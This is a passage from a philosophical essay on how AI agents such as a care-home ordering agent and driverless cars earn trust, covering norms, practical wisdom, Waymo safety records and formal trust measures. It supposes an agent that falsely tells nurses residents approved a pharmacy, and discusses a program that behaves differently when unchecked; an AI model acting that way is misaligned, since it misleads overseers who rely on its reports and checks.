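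With a flat sanction of more than one year in the prison version, cooperation pays even for someone certain that his partner will talk, so trust seems to make no difference. Kuipers calls cooperation coerced when a credible threat of punishment removes the risk of exploitation. But many norms are more selective. People condemn someone who betrays a loyal partner but care little if he betrays a cheat. If the sanction applies only when the partner stayed silent, the degree of trust affects whether it makes sense to cooperate, because cooperating pays when *p*, the confidence that the partner will stay silent, is greater than 1/*s*. With a sanction of two years, that means confidence above one half, and with four years, above one quarter.

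The sanction also has to matter to whoever makes the choice, and contempt doesn't matter to an ordering agent. Kuipers observes that if society refuses to admit a robot, only its designer, manufacturer or owner cares about the loss, and he thinks this should be enough to hold robots to the norms. The penalty then either falls on the owner, who has the agent redesigned, or becomes part of the quantity that the agent is built to maximise. In the second case the designers have already decided to build a trustworthy agent, and adding 1 to that quantity or subtracting 1 from it reflects their decision but doesn't explain how to carry it out.

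### Judgement and practical wisdom

A norm with a suitable sanction gives an agent a reason to comply, but the agent still has to work out what complying means in a given case. Aristotle called the skill of doing this well *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Sullins, in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, describes it as the ability to pick out the few right actions in a social situation from the many wrong ones, which are often easier and more profitable. He denies that it is logical deduction from rules of the form "in situation *x*, always do *y*". He argues that people meet any situation of real consequence only once, so nothing in their past is wholly sufficient for deducing what to do.

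Rules are still useful on this view, but people have to interpret them. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) uses the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between rules that work as fixed algorithms and rules that work as models, which people adapt using judgment gained from experience. "Give a pharmacy only what it needs" is a good rule of the second kind. A nurse who knows about the violent husband will apply it differently from one who doesn't.

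Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have practical wisdom, or phronesis. Groff and Symons (2023) argue that full moral virtue, as Aristotle understood it, is hard to capture in a straightforward algorithm. Gerdes, in *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, thinks engineers may eventually build an "as if" version, but that it would not make the robot an ethical agent. Bringsjord agrees that a truly phronetic robot is impossible, but says he can already engineer a "zombie" one in his laboratory. Vallor, in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, says practical wisdom combines moral perception, appropriate emotion, imagination and other capacities, and finds none of them in artificial agents. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, could plan with something like creativity, but she thinks it did not understand what its problem meant in the world. She would still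 keep artificial phronesis as an ideal for judging designs, because it discourages rigid ones.

Sullins (2020), in *Artificial Phronēsis*, proposes a functional equivalent of practical wisdom, a system that interacts ethically with people and other agents even in new situations that need creative solutions. He takes no position on whether anyone will ever build one, and warns that designers may produce something that only looks ethical. His argument from unique situations seems weaker than it first appears, because it applies to people as well. A nurse facing a new case also has only her nature, upbringing and experience to rely on. If these are enough for her, the uniqueness of the case can't be what rules the machine out, and Sullins would have to say what else she has. He looks to John Dewey, who tried to ground practical wisdom in nature, for an account that might extend to other kinds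 of agents.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) objects that Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations, has data and statistical calculation where a person making a judgement would have reasons. Language models now write out reasons when asked, so the objection must be that those reasons did not produce the verdict.

The care home's agent could make up for a lack of practical wisdom by handing difficult cases to someone who has it, but only if it could tell which cases are difficult, and that already takes some practical wisdom. A clerk who sends the date of birth without a second thought lacks moral perception in Vallor's sense. An agent with no moral perception would refer only the cases that match a list. As a partial remedy, Sullins (2023) suggests letting people follow an elder-care robot's inner dialogue as it reasons. A nurse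 who had time to read the dialogue might then notice an ethical problem that the robot had missed.

### Does agreement make anything right?

The metaethical claim is much more ambitious. Philosophers who ground morality in agreement, called contractualists or contractarians, rarely mean the agreements people have actually reached. John Rawls, whom Kuipers quotes, has people choose principles of justice "behind a veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement*, derives moral constraints from bargains that rational, self-interested people would make. He argues that such people do better in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma if they become disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition.

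Actual agreement is a poor guide to what is right. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, complains that attempts to build ethics into machines often assume that ethics is only what most people currently believe. The history of slavery shows that most people can be wrong. A realist can easily explain that error as a mistake about a fact that didn't depend on the majority's opinion. Sparrow also argues that moral argument makes no sense unless something could settle it.

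Scanlon and Rawls can reply that the actual consensus on slavery does not count, because slaves could reasonably reject slavery and nobody would choose it without knowing whether she would be a slave. The realist can then ask why the terms must be reasonable to everyone, or why people must choose in ignorance of their own position. If the answer is that anything else would be unfair, then at least one moral truth existed before anybody agreed to it. Gauthier avoids this problem by starting from self-interest, but his approach excludes people with nothing to offer in a bargain, which in a care home could include a resident with advanced dementia.

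The same objection applies to Kuipers's theory if it is read as an account of what is right. Slaveholders who trusted one another could cooperate very well. Kuipers admits that a society whose members trust one another, cooperate and benefit from its strength can still treat outsiders badly. He also notes that the norms that mark people as members encourage racism and discrimination against everyone else. His theory explains why societies have moralities, but a society's morality can be wrong even if the society has excellent reasons for having one.

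Someone who holds only the descriptive and practical claims has an easier reply. If a community has agreed on something unjust, that is a reason to keep arguing, and a fixed code would not have helped, because a code written by slaveholders would have allowed slavery. This is a good reply, but it depends on who takes part in the argument. Suppose the staff unanimously decide to give a supplier the residents' diagnoses in return for a discount. An agent that took their agreement as final would send the files. The home therefore needs some limits that the staff can't lift by agreement, such as the resident's own consent, and the agent needs a way to object. Whoever sets the limits can be wrong too, so those limits must also be open to argument, preferably from people who would not benefit from the discount.

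### Do machines share the question of how to live?

Sparrow's deeper objection, which he draws from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, is that people can't hand their moral problems over to someone else. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments. Brian's choice is sensible because anyone could do the calculation for him. Adam's decision remains his own even if he follows the app's advice, and he can't pass on to the app any regret he comes to feel.

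This shows that Adam should not have handed the decision over. Obeying a panel of living experts would have been just as shallow, so we can learn little about machines from this example alone. Sparrow's further argument about machines is that the force of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life, and that the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. A machine has no such life, and could offer only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

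But Sparrow accepts that some advice, such as an explanation of a concept, has value regardless of its source, although he thinks it often fails to move anyone. Much of the argument over the date of birth is of this kind. If the agent points out that nobody has asked the resident, the nurse can see that this is true and important, whether or not the agent has ever been afraid of anyone. Kuipers likewise thinks robots can follow social norms without being "true moral agents" who can take responsibility for what they do. Deciding whether to end a resident's treatment is much more like Adam's problem, so Sparrow's objection is a good reason to keep the agent's role in that decision small.

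Delacroix worries about how machines would change their moral views. People live largely by habit, and breaking a habit takes effort and can be painful, so an encounter that upsets their habits can make them rethink how they live. Delacroix thinks such surprises play an important part in human moral change. A computer can detect that its data no longer fit its model, but it has no habits of this kind to lose. She concludes that the moral outlooks of people and autonomous machines would probably diverge until neither could understand the other.

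That prediction is speculative. Language models begin with a great deal of human morality because they learn from human writing, but Delacroix's argument concerns how views change rather than where they start. She also sees a use for the difference. People can become too comfortable to question their own practices, and she wants decision-support systems to jolt them out of that comfort regularly. An ordering agent might ask why the home sends full birth dates when half its suppliers accept a reference number. The staff, who would have to live with the norm, would then decide whether to change it.

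## Why should trust be earned through interaction?

The ordering agent's makers tested it before they sold it, but they could not have tested it on a norm that the staff adopted last month. To find out whether the agent now waits for a resident to approve a pharmacy before it sends her details, someone has to tell it about the norm and then look at what it discloses. The argument that machines must earn trust through interaction generalises from cases like this:

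1. The norms an agent has to follow are partly local, and they change.
2. No test before deployment covers them all.
3. The agent's conduct among the people it affects is therefore evidence that nothing else supplies.
4. So people should withhold trust until they have seen that conduct.

Many norms are local, but some of the most serious are the same everywhere. No care home wants its agent to order ten times the maximum dose or sell a diagnosis. A tester can check for these failures before the agent arrives, so the argument gives the manager no special reason to wait and see about them. The argument applies to norms that may differ between homes, such as who hears first about a substitution.

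The claim about tests holds even for norms that never change. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, observe that hundreds of engineers at different companies may contribute to one machine, and that perhaps none of them fully understands how the whole machine will respond to new inputs. A record of conduct doesn't cover every norm either, since the agent might work in the home for years before a pharmacy asks about a resident who is hiding from her husband. But conduct is still better evidence than a test, because it consists of cases that arise in the home, including some that no tester imagined, and because the people affected can object. When a resident complains that the agent told her daughter about a new prescription, the staff may discover a norm that nobody had thought to write down. The manager could collect realistic cases without any interaction by running the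 agent silently alongside a nurse and comparing their decisions, but the agent would then disclose nothing for residents to object to.

The argument is weakest where it concludes that people should withhold trust. An agent can never start if people won't trust it until it has acted and won't let it act until they trust it. The home avoids this by letting the agent draft orders that a nurse reads, which requires very little trust. A car company can likewise begin with a human behind the wheel, but at some point the human has to get out, and pedestrians who never agreed to the risk then bear part of it. If the machine already drives better than people do, each month of waiting also means injuries that it would have prevented. The argument therefore supports only the claim that, where local norms matter, people shouldn't be very confident in an agent before they have seen it at work. How much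 the agent may do in the meantime also depends on the harm it could cause and on who would suffer it.

### Kuipers's self-driving car

In Kuipers's version, an agent earns trust by showing that its behaviour "consistently accords with the norms of society". His main example is the self-driving car. People often ask what such a car should do if it must either hit a pedestrian or crash and injure its passengers. Kuipers calls this the Deadly Dilemma. Either choice seems to destroy trust, since the public won't want cars that sacrifice pedestrians on its roads, and nobody will want to buy a car that sacrifices its owner.

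Kuipers thinks this problem gets too much attention, because it is extremely rare. Ordinary driving gives the car far more chances to show how it behaves. It can obey traffic laws, signal its intentions, take turns and give way as a courtesy. Near misses, which seem bound to end badly but have a third option that a car with fast reactions may find, are also more common than true dilemmas. Afterwards, it may be possible to identify an earlier point at which a different choice would have avoided the danger. For example, a good driver slows down as soon as a ball bounces out from between parked cars, because a child may be chasing it.

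None of this requires the car to be a true moral agent, so even a sceptic about trust in machines could accept nearly all of Kuipers's account and call the result earned reliance rather than trust.

Kuipers adds that if cars share the same ethical knowledge, each car's behaviour is evidence about all the others, so people could judge the whole fleet quickly. One human driver's good manners reveal little about the next driver's. But the same applies to faults in the fleet. If one car misreads a school bus's stop sign, the rest probably will too. Kuipers sets aside variation in norms between societies. A fleet that has learned when to give way in one city may have to earn some of its trust again in the next.

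### Has a good record raised public trust?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a long enough record to test this idea. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, a Czech report on the company's figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, 82% fewer than the 2.34 for human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and it leaves out motorways, doesn't adjust for the time of day, and covers places where it hardly ever snows. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American body, studied about 80 million kilometres of Waymo's driving and found almost the same reduction, 81%.

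This is an impressive record of not hurting people, but it is less informative about whether the cars follow norms. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the institute counted only collisions, leaving out cars that stopped in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* mentions dozens of complaints in Austin about stalling, speeding and crashing, and others about cars illegally passing school buses. By Kuipers's standard, a car that illegally passed school buses for years would not have earned trust, even if it never hit a child.

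Public trust has risen much less than the record would suggest. AAA, the motoring organisation, found that 55% of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. In 2025 about 60% were afraid, while the share who would trust such a car had risen from 9% to 13% in a year, as Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Living near the cars doesn't seem to be enough to create trust. In Los Angeles, the institute found that Waymo had 71% fewer crashes than human drivers, yet most of the 1,280 county residents in a university survey doubted that such services were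 safe, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

People who have ridden in self-driving cars are much more positive about them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 40% of them would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. People who already liked the idea were more likely to take a ride, but that explains less of the change in opinion reported in Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). There, 83% of riders told the research firm Cox Automotive that their opinion had improved after riding.

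Direct experience therefore seems to increase trust more than published statistics do. This supports the argument from interaction less than it seems to, because a ride gives a passenger almost no evidence about safety. At Waymo's own rates, the chance of an injury crash on a ten-kilometre trip is about 4 in a million, compared with about 23 in a million with a human driver, so the passenger will almost certainly arrive unhurt either way. She can observe whether the car brakes smoothly and waits for people to cross, and the ride is a fair sample of that behaviour. If she concludes that the car is safer than a taxi driver, she may well be right, but she didn't learn that from the ride.

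Some distrust of driverless cars has little to do with how they drive. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a study of 4,631 American adults in which around 85% expected the cars to eliminate jobs and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. Like the insurance customer's healthy distrust, these worries are about what companies do with the technology, so even a long record of safe driving could not resolve them.

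### Build ethics in, or trust the institutions

Allen and colleagues want engineers to build the capacity for ethical decisions into machines. They argue that people can trust a multipurpose machine working far from its owner only if they are confident that its behaviour satisfies the appropriate norms, and that ordinary product safety does not provide this confidence. A complex machine that unknowingly causes harm may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but the harm still occurs, so the machine has to recognise possible harms and choose its actions accordingly.

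Somebody would still have to check that the engineers had succeeded, and Allen and colleagues' own remarks about unpredictable systems suggest this would be hard to do before deployment. They also accept part of the case for earning trust. Passengers have been sceptical of driverless underground trains since London first tested them in 1964. Allen and colleagues expect a good safety record to overcome some of this resistance, though they think most passengers would still prefer human judgement in a crisis no programmer had foreseen.

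Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build ethical machines, emphasise consistency and transparency. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), they describe a machine that learns an ethical principle from cases on which applied ethicists agree. The learning process has to resolve any contradictions, and the principle then governs everything the machine does. People can inspect both the principle and the cases behind it. The care-home manager would value this, but an agent could be perfectly consistent and still send every pharmacy every date of birth. The ethicists' cases also wouldn't include a norm that a few nurses had just worked out between them. Erica Neely, another contributor, doubts that trust requires perfect consistency, because we trust people for what they do most of the time. That standard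 may be sensible for colleagues, but it is too low for tasks involving blood thinners.

Another option is to trust the makers and regulators instead of the machine. In a survey commissioned by the American group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and reported in its *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The second figure may be unreliable, because the group campaigns for such requirements and people are not very good at predicting what will reassure them. Still, it makes sense to want experts to examine the record, since no pedestrian can assess 271 million miles of driving for herself.

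A certificate's value depends on who did the examining. FOX 7 Austin reports that companies in Texas certify themselves by giving the state a written statement that their vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. Even a strict inspector can't certify that an agent follows norms the inspector has never heard of. Good regulators also need evidence of conduct, such as the crash reports that 78% of respondents to the road-safety group's poll wanted companies to give the government. Certification can reasonably decide whether an agent may start work in a care home, but the staff still have to see whether it fits their home.

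### Is public trust a reason to build moral machines?

Some machine ethicists argue that giving machines moral competence would increase public trust in them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject this as a reason for building such machines. They point out that people accept phones that track their location, but this doesn't make the tracking acceptable. They also argue that what is needed depends on what the public is supposed to trust. Algorithms must be open to scrutiny, designers need a code of conduct, and development processes need standards and certificates. None of these measures requires a machine that reasons about ethics. Finally, they find it inconsistent for machine ethicists to say that robots need moral competence because nobody can predict what complex robots will do, and then to ask people to trust these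 robots.

Alejandro Rosas replies in Poulsen and colleagues that the charge of inconsistency misunderstands which kind of unpredictability is dangerous. AlphaGo's next move is unpredictable but harmless. Rosas argues that the danger comes from a machine that can work out the facts of any situation but has no moral directives, and that giving it directives reduces the danger. This is a good reply to the charge, although it assumes that the directives work.

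Alan Winfield, who also builds ethical robots, largely sides with the critics on public trust. He says nobody knows whether moral machines would increase that trust, because nobody has run proper field trials. He thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot what it would do if she fell, and get a plain answer. If the robot then behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it over time, but he doubts that its "ethical" behaviours would contribute much to that trust.

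In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictability from interpersonal trust, which is based on understanding why someone acts. Moral competence could reduce the first and increase the second. A simple bomb reliably explodes, whereas a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child, so it is harder to predict but its reasons are easier to endorse. They add that interpersonal trust typically builds through repeated interaction, and conclude that trust counts neither for nor against moral machines in general.

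That conclusion seems right, and it doesn't weaken the argument for earning trust. The hope that people will trust a machine is a poor reason to build it, because a good advertising campaign might also win their trust. An agent that only reorders paracetamol can earn trust in that task without moral reasoning.

### When trust makes people trustworthy

Trust between people can help produce good conduct as well as respond to it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), calls this trust-responsiveness. Most people want others to think well of them. Someone who openly relies on a colleague shows that she thinks well of him, and he would lose her good opinion by letting her down, so even a fairly selfish colleague has a reason to do what she is relying on him to do. Victoria McGeer, in *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008), gives hope a larger role. She argues that a trustor's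 hopeful picture of what someone could be can help that person live up to it.

This can make it reasonable to trust someone slightly more than the evidence supports. Suppose the manager wants at least 98 in 100 stock orders to be right before she stops checking them. A new nurse gets 97 right while someone checks her work, but would get 99 right if she knew the manager was counting on her. Waiting for better evidence won't help, because only the manager's trust would produce it. Suppose the ordering agent also gets 97 right. If being trusted doesn't improve its work as it does the nurse's, it will still get 97 right when the checking stops, and the manager will have removed a safeguard without making the orders more accurate.

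Engineers could write a program that takes more care when it detects that nobody will check its work. Kuipers lists trust responsiveness among the more sophisticated utility measures that researchers have tried, but judges these measures inadequate for real decisions because they assume very simple interactions and require too much knowledge and computation. Even a program that did take more care would be responding to the absence of a check, and wouldn't need to care what the manager thought of it. It would also be hard to test, because it behaves differently when nobody is watching, and the manager would normally prefer a program whose behaviour doesn't change at all.

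A learning agent comes closer to being trust-responsive. If the manager lets it handle more kinds of orders, it meets more cases and may improve. But it would improve just as much if she gave it those orders out of laziness, so the improvement comes from practice rather than trust. The people who built the agent, however, can be trust-responsive in the full sense. A company that knows a care home is relying on its product may work harder on it, if only to protect its reputation.

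If no machine is trust-responsive, trusting one early, as parents do with teenagers, won't make it more trustworthy. "Earning" trust also no longer implies deserving it. A nurse with ten faultless years can fairly complain if her manager still checks everything she does, because she deserves better. But a manager who narrows an agent's powers for a weak reason, or for none, may be wasteful without being unfair to the agent, however good its record.

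## How can degrees of trust be measured?

In its first months, the care home's agent has placed 98 stock orders and proposed 8 substitutes for blood thinners. A pharmacist has checked them all and found nothing wrong. The agent has also told nurses three times that a resident had approved a new pharmacy when nobody had asked her, and the staff don't know this yet. The manager wants to know how much confidence the orders and substitutes justify. Ideally, a measure of trust would also reveal the false reports.

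Researchers have tried to measure trust in an agent by counting its successes, observing how much others supervise it, and asking people what they think of it. These measures can give different results because people may distrust an agent that does excellent work, or leave an agent's poor work unchecked.

### Trustworthiness as a success rate

Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* analyses trust between programs, which she calls e-trust. She starts with programs because people trust for many reasons, whereas a program uses criteria that its designer set or that it learned by following the designer's rules. The programs in her model are ideally rational and have no feelings.

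Earlier accounts had equated trustworthiness with the trustor's beliefs about the trustee. Taddeo uses a count instead:

trustworthiness = successful actions ÷ all actions towards a similar goal

The home's agent scores 1 for both stock orders (98/98) and substitutes (8/8). Each score covers only one kind of goal. In Taddeo's example, a program may be trustworthy at collecting data about a user's purchases but not at protecting the user's privacy.

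The trustor then compares the score with a threshold. The designer can fix this threshold, or the agents can calculate it from the average performance in their system. The threshold has a minimum, because trusting another agent is pointless if it brings more risk than doing the job oneself and no more benefit. If a nurse gets 97 orders in 100 right, an agent that gets 95 right may fall below the threshold, unless the time it saves makes up for the extra errors.

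Taddeo also sets the threshold above the average, on the grounds that rational agents want the best partners. Some agents will therefore always fall below it, however good they all are. Suppose three suppliers' agents fill 99.0%, 99.2% and 99.7% of orders correctly. The average is 99.3%, so only the third can qualify, although all three may be better than any nurse. If they all improved by the same amount, the first two would still fail, and if they all performed equally well, none would pass. Such a threshold may be a reasonable way to choose the best supplier, but it can't establish whether a supplier is good enough.

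In this model, an agent cannot be trusted until it has a record. Taddeo compares two agents without records to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who at first deal with each other without trust. She describes trustworthiness as a record of an agent's past actions that any other agent can consult, so one agent can trust another before their first transaction.

She also writes that a high score guarantees good conduct in future, which a count of past successes can't do. Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, imagines that Jack has done a task every time Jill asked. If she knows nothing else about him, Buechner thinks she should not trust him to do it again, because he may have done it only on a whim and could change his mind. This seems too strong, since after a thousand times Jill has good reason to expect him to do it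 again. But Buechner is right that the record doesn't show why Jack did the task, and his reason could matter a great deal when circumstances change. An ordering agent won't lose interest as Jack might, but its record may be perfect only because nothing difficult has come up.

### Reading trust from supervision

Taddeo treats trust as a property of a relation between agents. She writes buyer *A*'s purchase of goods *g* from seller *B* as P(A, B, g), and trust, as a property of that purchase, as T(P(A, B, g)). A purchase with this property takes the buyer less effort, because the buyer has chosen a trustworthy seller and can leave part of the work to the seller without supervising.

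She argues that if trust were a relation between *A* and *B* alone, anyone who trusted an eBay seller would also have to trust him as a lawyer or an astronaut. The familiar three-place form, "*A* trusts *B* to sell honestly", avoids this problem just as well as her definition does. The more useful part of her definition is the link with effort, because one can measure time and energy.

Let *x* be the share of its resources that the trustor spends on supervising the trustee, from 0 to 1. Taddeo's formula for the level of trust, *y*, is:

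y = (1 − 2x)³

Suppose a nurse has an hour set aside for the evening's orders, and the agent drafts them.

| Time spent checking | *x* | 1 − 2*x* | Level of trust, *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 minutes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 minutes | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.216 |
| The whole hour | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Scores below zero mean distrust. The nurse who spends 48 minutes checking has nearly gone back to writing the orders herself.

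Taddeo chose the exponent rather than deriving it. It stands for other influences, such as how urgent the task is, and she allows any odd number. (An even number would turn distrust into trust.) The choice greatly affects the score. Fifteen minutes of checking gives 0.5 with an exponent of 1, 0.125 with 3, and about 0.03 with 5. Taddeo says a higher exponent represents a friendlier setting, where agents are in less danger and the same amount of supervision therefore indicates less trust. This works as long as *x* is below one half. Above that, a higher exponent brings the score closer to zero, so the score for 48 minutes rises from −0.6 to −0.216 to about −0.08. Heavy checking in a friendly setting would then indicate less distrust than the same checking in a dangerous one, when it should indicate more. With a fixed exponent, the formula can rank levels of trust, but a score of 0.512 does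 not mean about four times as much trust as 0.125.

People also supervise for reasons unrelated to their confidence. The manager was equally sure of the agent's substitutes for skin creams and blood thinners, but had a pharmacist check only the blood thinners. By Taddeo's formula, she could trust the agent with creams and distrust it with blood thinners. The formula comes closer to measuring the scope of trust than its degree. A nurse who has no time to check anything on a short-staffed night would get the maximum score of 1.

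Taddeo gives a similar case. One customer lets a bank pay her bills because she has read reviews and seen it pay them on time. Another picks a bank at random because he doesn't want to think about bills. Neither supervises the bank, so they get the same *y*. Taddeo's definition of e-trust excludes the second customer, since it requires the trustor to choose the trustee for its trustworthiness. But nobody could use *x* to tell the two customers apart. The formula can still be useful alongside the success rate. If the nurses hardly check an agent that often gets orders wrong, they probably trust it too much.

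### How much evidence is behind a score

The agent's record on stock orders should count for more than its record on blood thinners, but the success rate is 1 for both. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, offer a formula that takes the number of cases into account. After *r* successes and *s* failures:

expected reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each agent's record, so a new agent scores 0.5. Eight successes with no failures give 9/10, or 0.90, and 98 give 99/100, or 0.99. Adding these imaginary results is equivalent to assuming at the start that the agent's true reliability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

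The gap between 0.90 and 0.99 understates how different the two records are. Suppose the manager will stop checking a task only if the agent gets at least 98 in 100 cases right. Under the same starting assumption, the probability that the agent is this good after *n* successes and no failures is 1 − 0.98ⁿ⁺¹. That is about 17% after 8 substitutes and 86% after 98 orders. She might reasonably check stock orders less often, but she still knows very little about how well the agent handles blood thinners.

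Identical scores can be based on very different amounts of evidence. An agent with 89 successes and 9 failures also scores 0.90, and the manager can be fairly sure that it gets about nine cases in ten right. The agent with 8 successes might be almost perfect, but there is a 13% chance that its true reliability is below 0.8, compared with less than 1% for the agent with the longer record. A score of 0.5 could belong to an agent that has never done anything or to one that has failed 50 times in 100. The manager should probably test the first and get rid of the second, so she needs to see the number of cases next to the score.

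Jøsang and Ismail designed their system for online markets, where feedback is rarely just yes or no. A correct order that arrives late can count as half a success and half a failure. Important transactions can count for more, so that many good paracetamol orders don't hide a mistake with insulin. But this weighting also inflates the evidence. If each insulin order counts as ten, a single good one gives a score of 11/12, or 0.92, the same as ten good orders without weighting.

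Old evidence can also lose its relevance, for example when the maker updates the software. Jøsang and Ismail multiply all earlier evidence by a forgetting factor whenever a new report comes in. Suppose the agent gets 25 orders right, receives an update and gets the next 5 wrong. Without forgetting, it still scores 0.81. With a factor of 0.9, it scores 0.56, which is a much better warning. But good evidence fades too. With that factor, even a perfect agent never has more than the equivalent of ten successes and can't score above 0.92. A manager who requires 0.99 needs a factor closer to 1, and will then take longer to notice when an update has broken something.

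### Tavani's levels of trust

Tavani starts with the kind of agent rather than its results. He uses hypothetical scenarios to distinguish four levels of trust, which loosely correspond to Moor's four kinds of ethical agent. The levels reflect how autonomous the agent is, how much the person trusting it has at risk, and whether the two interact directly or indirectly. The care home has an example of each of Moor's kinds.

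| Kind of agent | Example in the care home | What people trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact | A clock that reminds a nurse to start the evening round | Keep time |
| Implicit ethical | A fixed block on orders above the maximum dose | Stop a dangerous order |
| Explicit ethical | An agent that weighs a resident's privacy against an urgent delivery | Decide what to disclose |
| Full ethical | A human nurse | Make such decisions and answer for them |

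These levels are probably not degrees of trust. In *Trust – distinguishing forms, kinds, and degrees*, the philosopher Lloyd Carr separates how strongly we trust from the different ways we trust different sorts of agents, and complains that writers on trust often confuse the two. By Carr's definitions, Tavani's levels look much more like kinds. The manager may be almost certain that the dose block works but have serious doubts about an agent that weighs privacy, so she may well have less confidence at the higher level.

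The factors behind the levels can also conflict. The dose block has almost no autonomy, but someone could die if it fails. An agent that chooses between two equally safe supplement drinks has more autonomy but can do little damage. A single scale can't rank these two cases. The levels are more useful for deciding what evidence to collect. A few days are enough to test a clock, but trusting an agent with disclosures requires reviewing what it has disclosed and why.

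Trust is also hard to measure when people interact with an agent only indirectly. Most residents never deal with the ordering agent, and if they trust it, it is because they trust the home. *Trusting the (ro)botic other* (2016) describes institutions as "zones of trust", in which people assume that someone has tested the machines, and argues that people are relying on the institution's accountability. Buechner supports this in later work, arguing that artificial agents have no self and so can't know that they are responsible for anything, and that people can trust them only as surrogates for human actors in an institution. A survey of residents' trust in the agent might therefore mostly measure their trust in the home, and the score could fall after a food-poisoning outbreak in the kitchen.

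### Asking people about several kinds of trust

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, to find out what people expect of a robot, a person or even an animal. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), they accept that a single question, such as "Do you trust the agent to place stock orders?", may be enough when the task is clear. But often nobody can list in advance everything the trustee might do, so they ask instead about the qualities that would guide its actions.

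They began with 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness and asked people whether each was closer to trust in an agent's capacity or to personal trust. They expected two groups of words but found four. In a second study, people sorted 32 words into labelled bins and mostly reproduced those groups. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the first version of the questionnaire, which has four words for each group, as follows.

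| Dimension | Words | A matching question about the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Does it order on time every week? |
| Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Can it find a suitable substitute? |
| Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Does it tell nurses what it really did? |
| Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Does it protect residents' details? |

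Raters score each word from 0 to 7 or choose "Does Not Fit". They need the last option because a nurse rating a program may think it absurd to call it principled, and a forced score would be meaningless. Raters choose "Does Not Fit" more often for simpler robots, especially for the moral words.

For the second version of their trust measure, Malle and Ullman had 92 people sort 41 terms into up to six unlabeled groups. This produced a fifth dimension, benevolence. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the words for this dimension as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill". The result fits Baier's view that trust relies on goodwill, but it only shows how people group words about trust and doesn't settle whether a machine could have goodwill.

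People may not make all these distinctions when they judge an actual agent. For *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle recruited 798 people online to read about a robot in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane. In the airport story, the robot picked out travellers for body searches. Participants rated how reliable, capable, sincere and ethical the robot was, then rated it again after learning that its behaviour had changed. For example, it might now complete its task 4 times in 10 instead of 7, or disregard the airport's procedures. The ratings for reliable and capable moved together, as did those for sincere and ethical. Malle and Ullman report that later studies also usually find only two factors. But in Ullman's doctoral research, learning about an agent's kindness changed people's ratings of its benevolence more than their other ratings, so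 people may sometimes draw finer distinctions.

The 2019 experiment gives little assurance that the scale would register dishonesty. Some participants learned that the robot now gave the reason for its choices, and others that it did not give the real reason. This information about sincerity accounted for at most 3% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13% to 23% for information about following procedures. People may not care much about candour in a security robot, or one sentence may have been too little to make them care.

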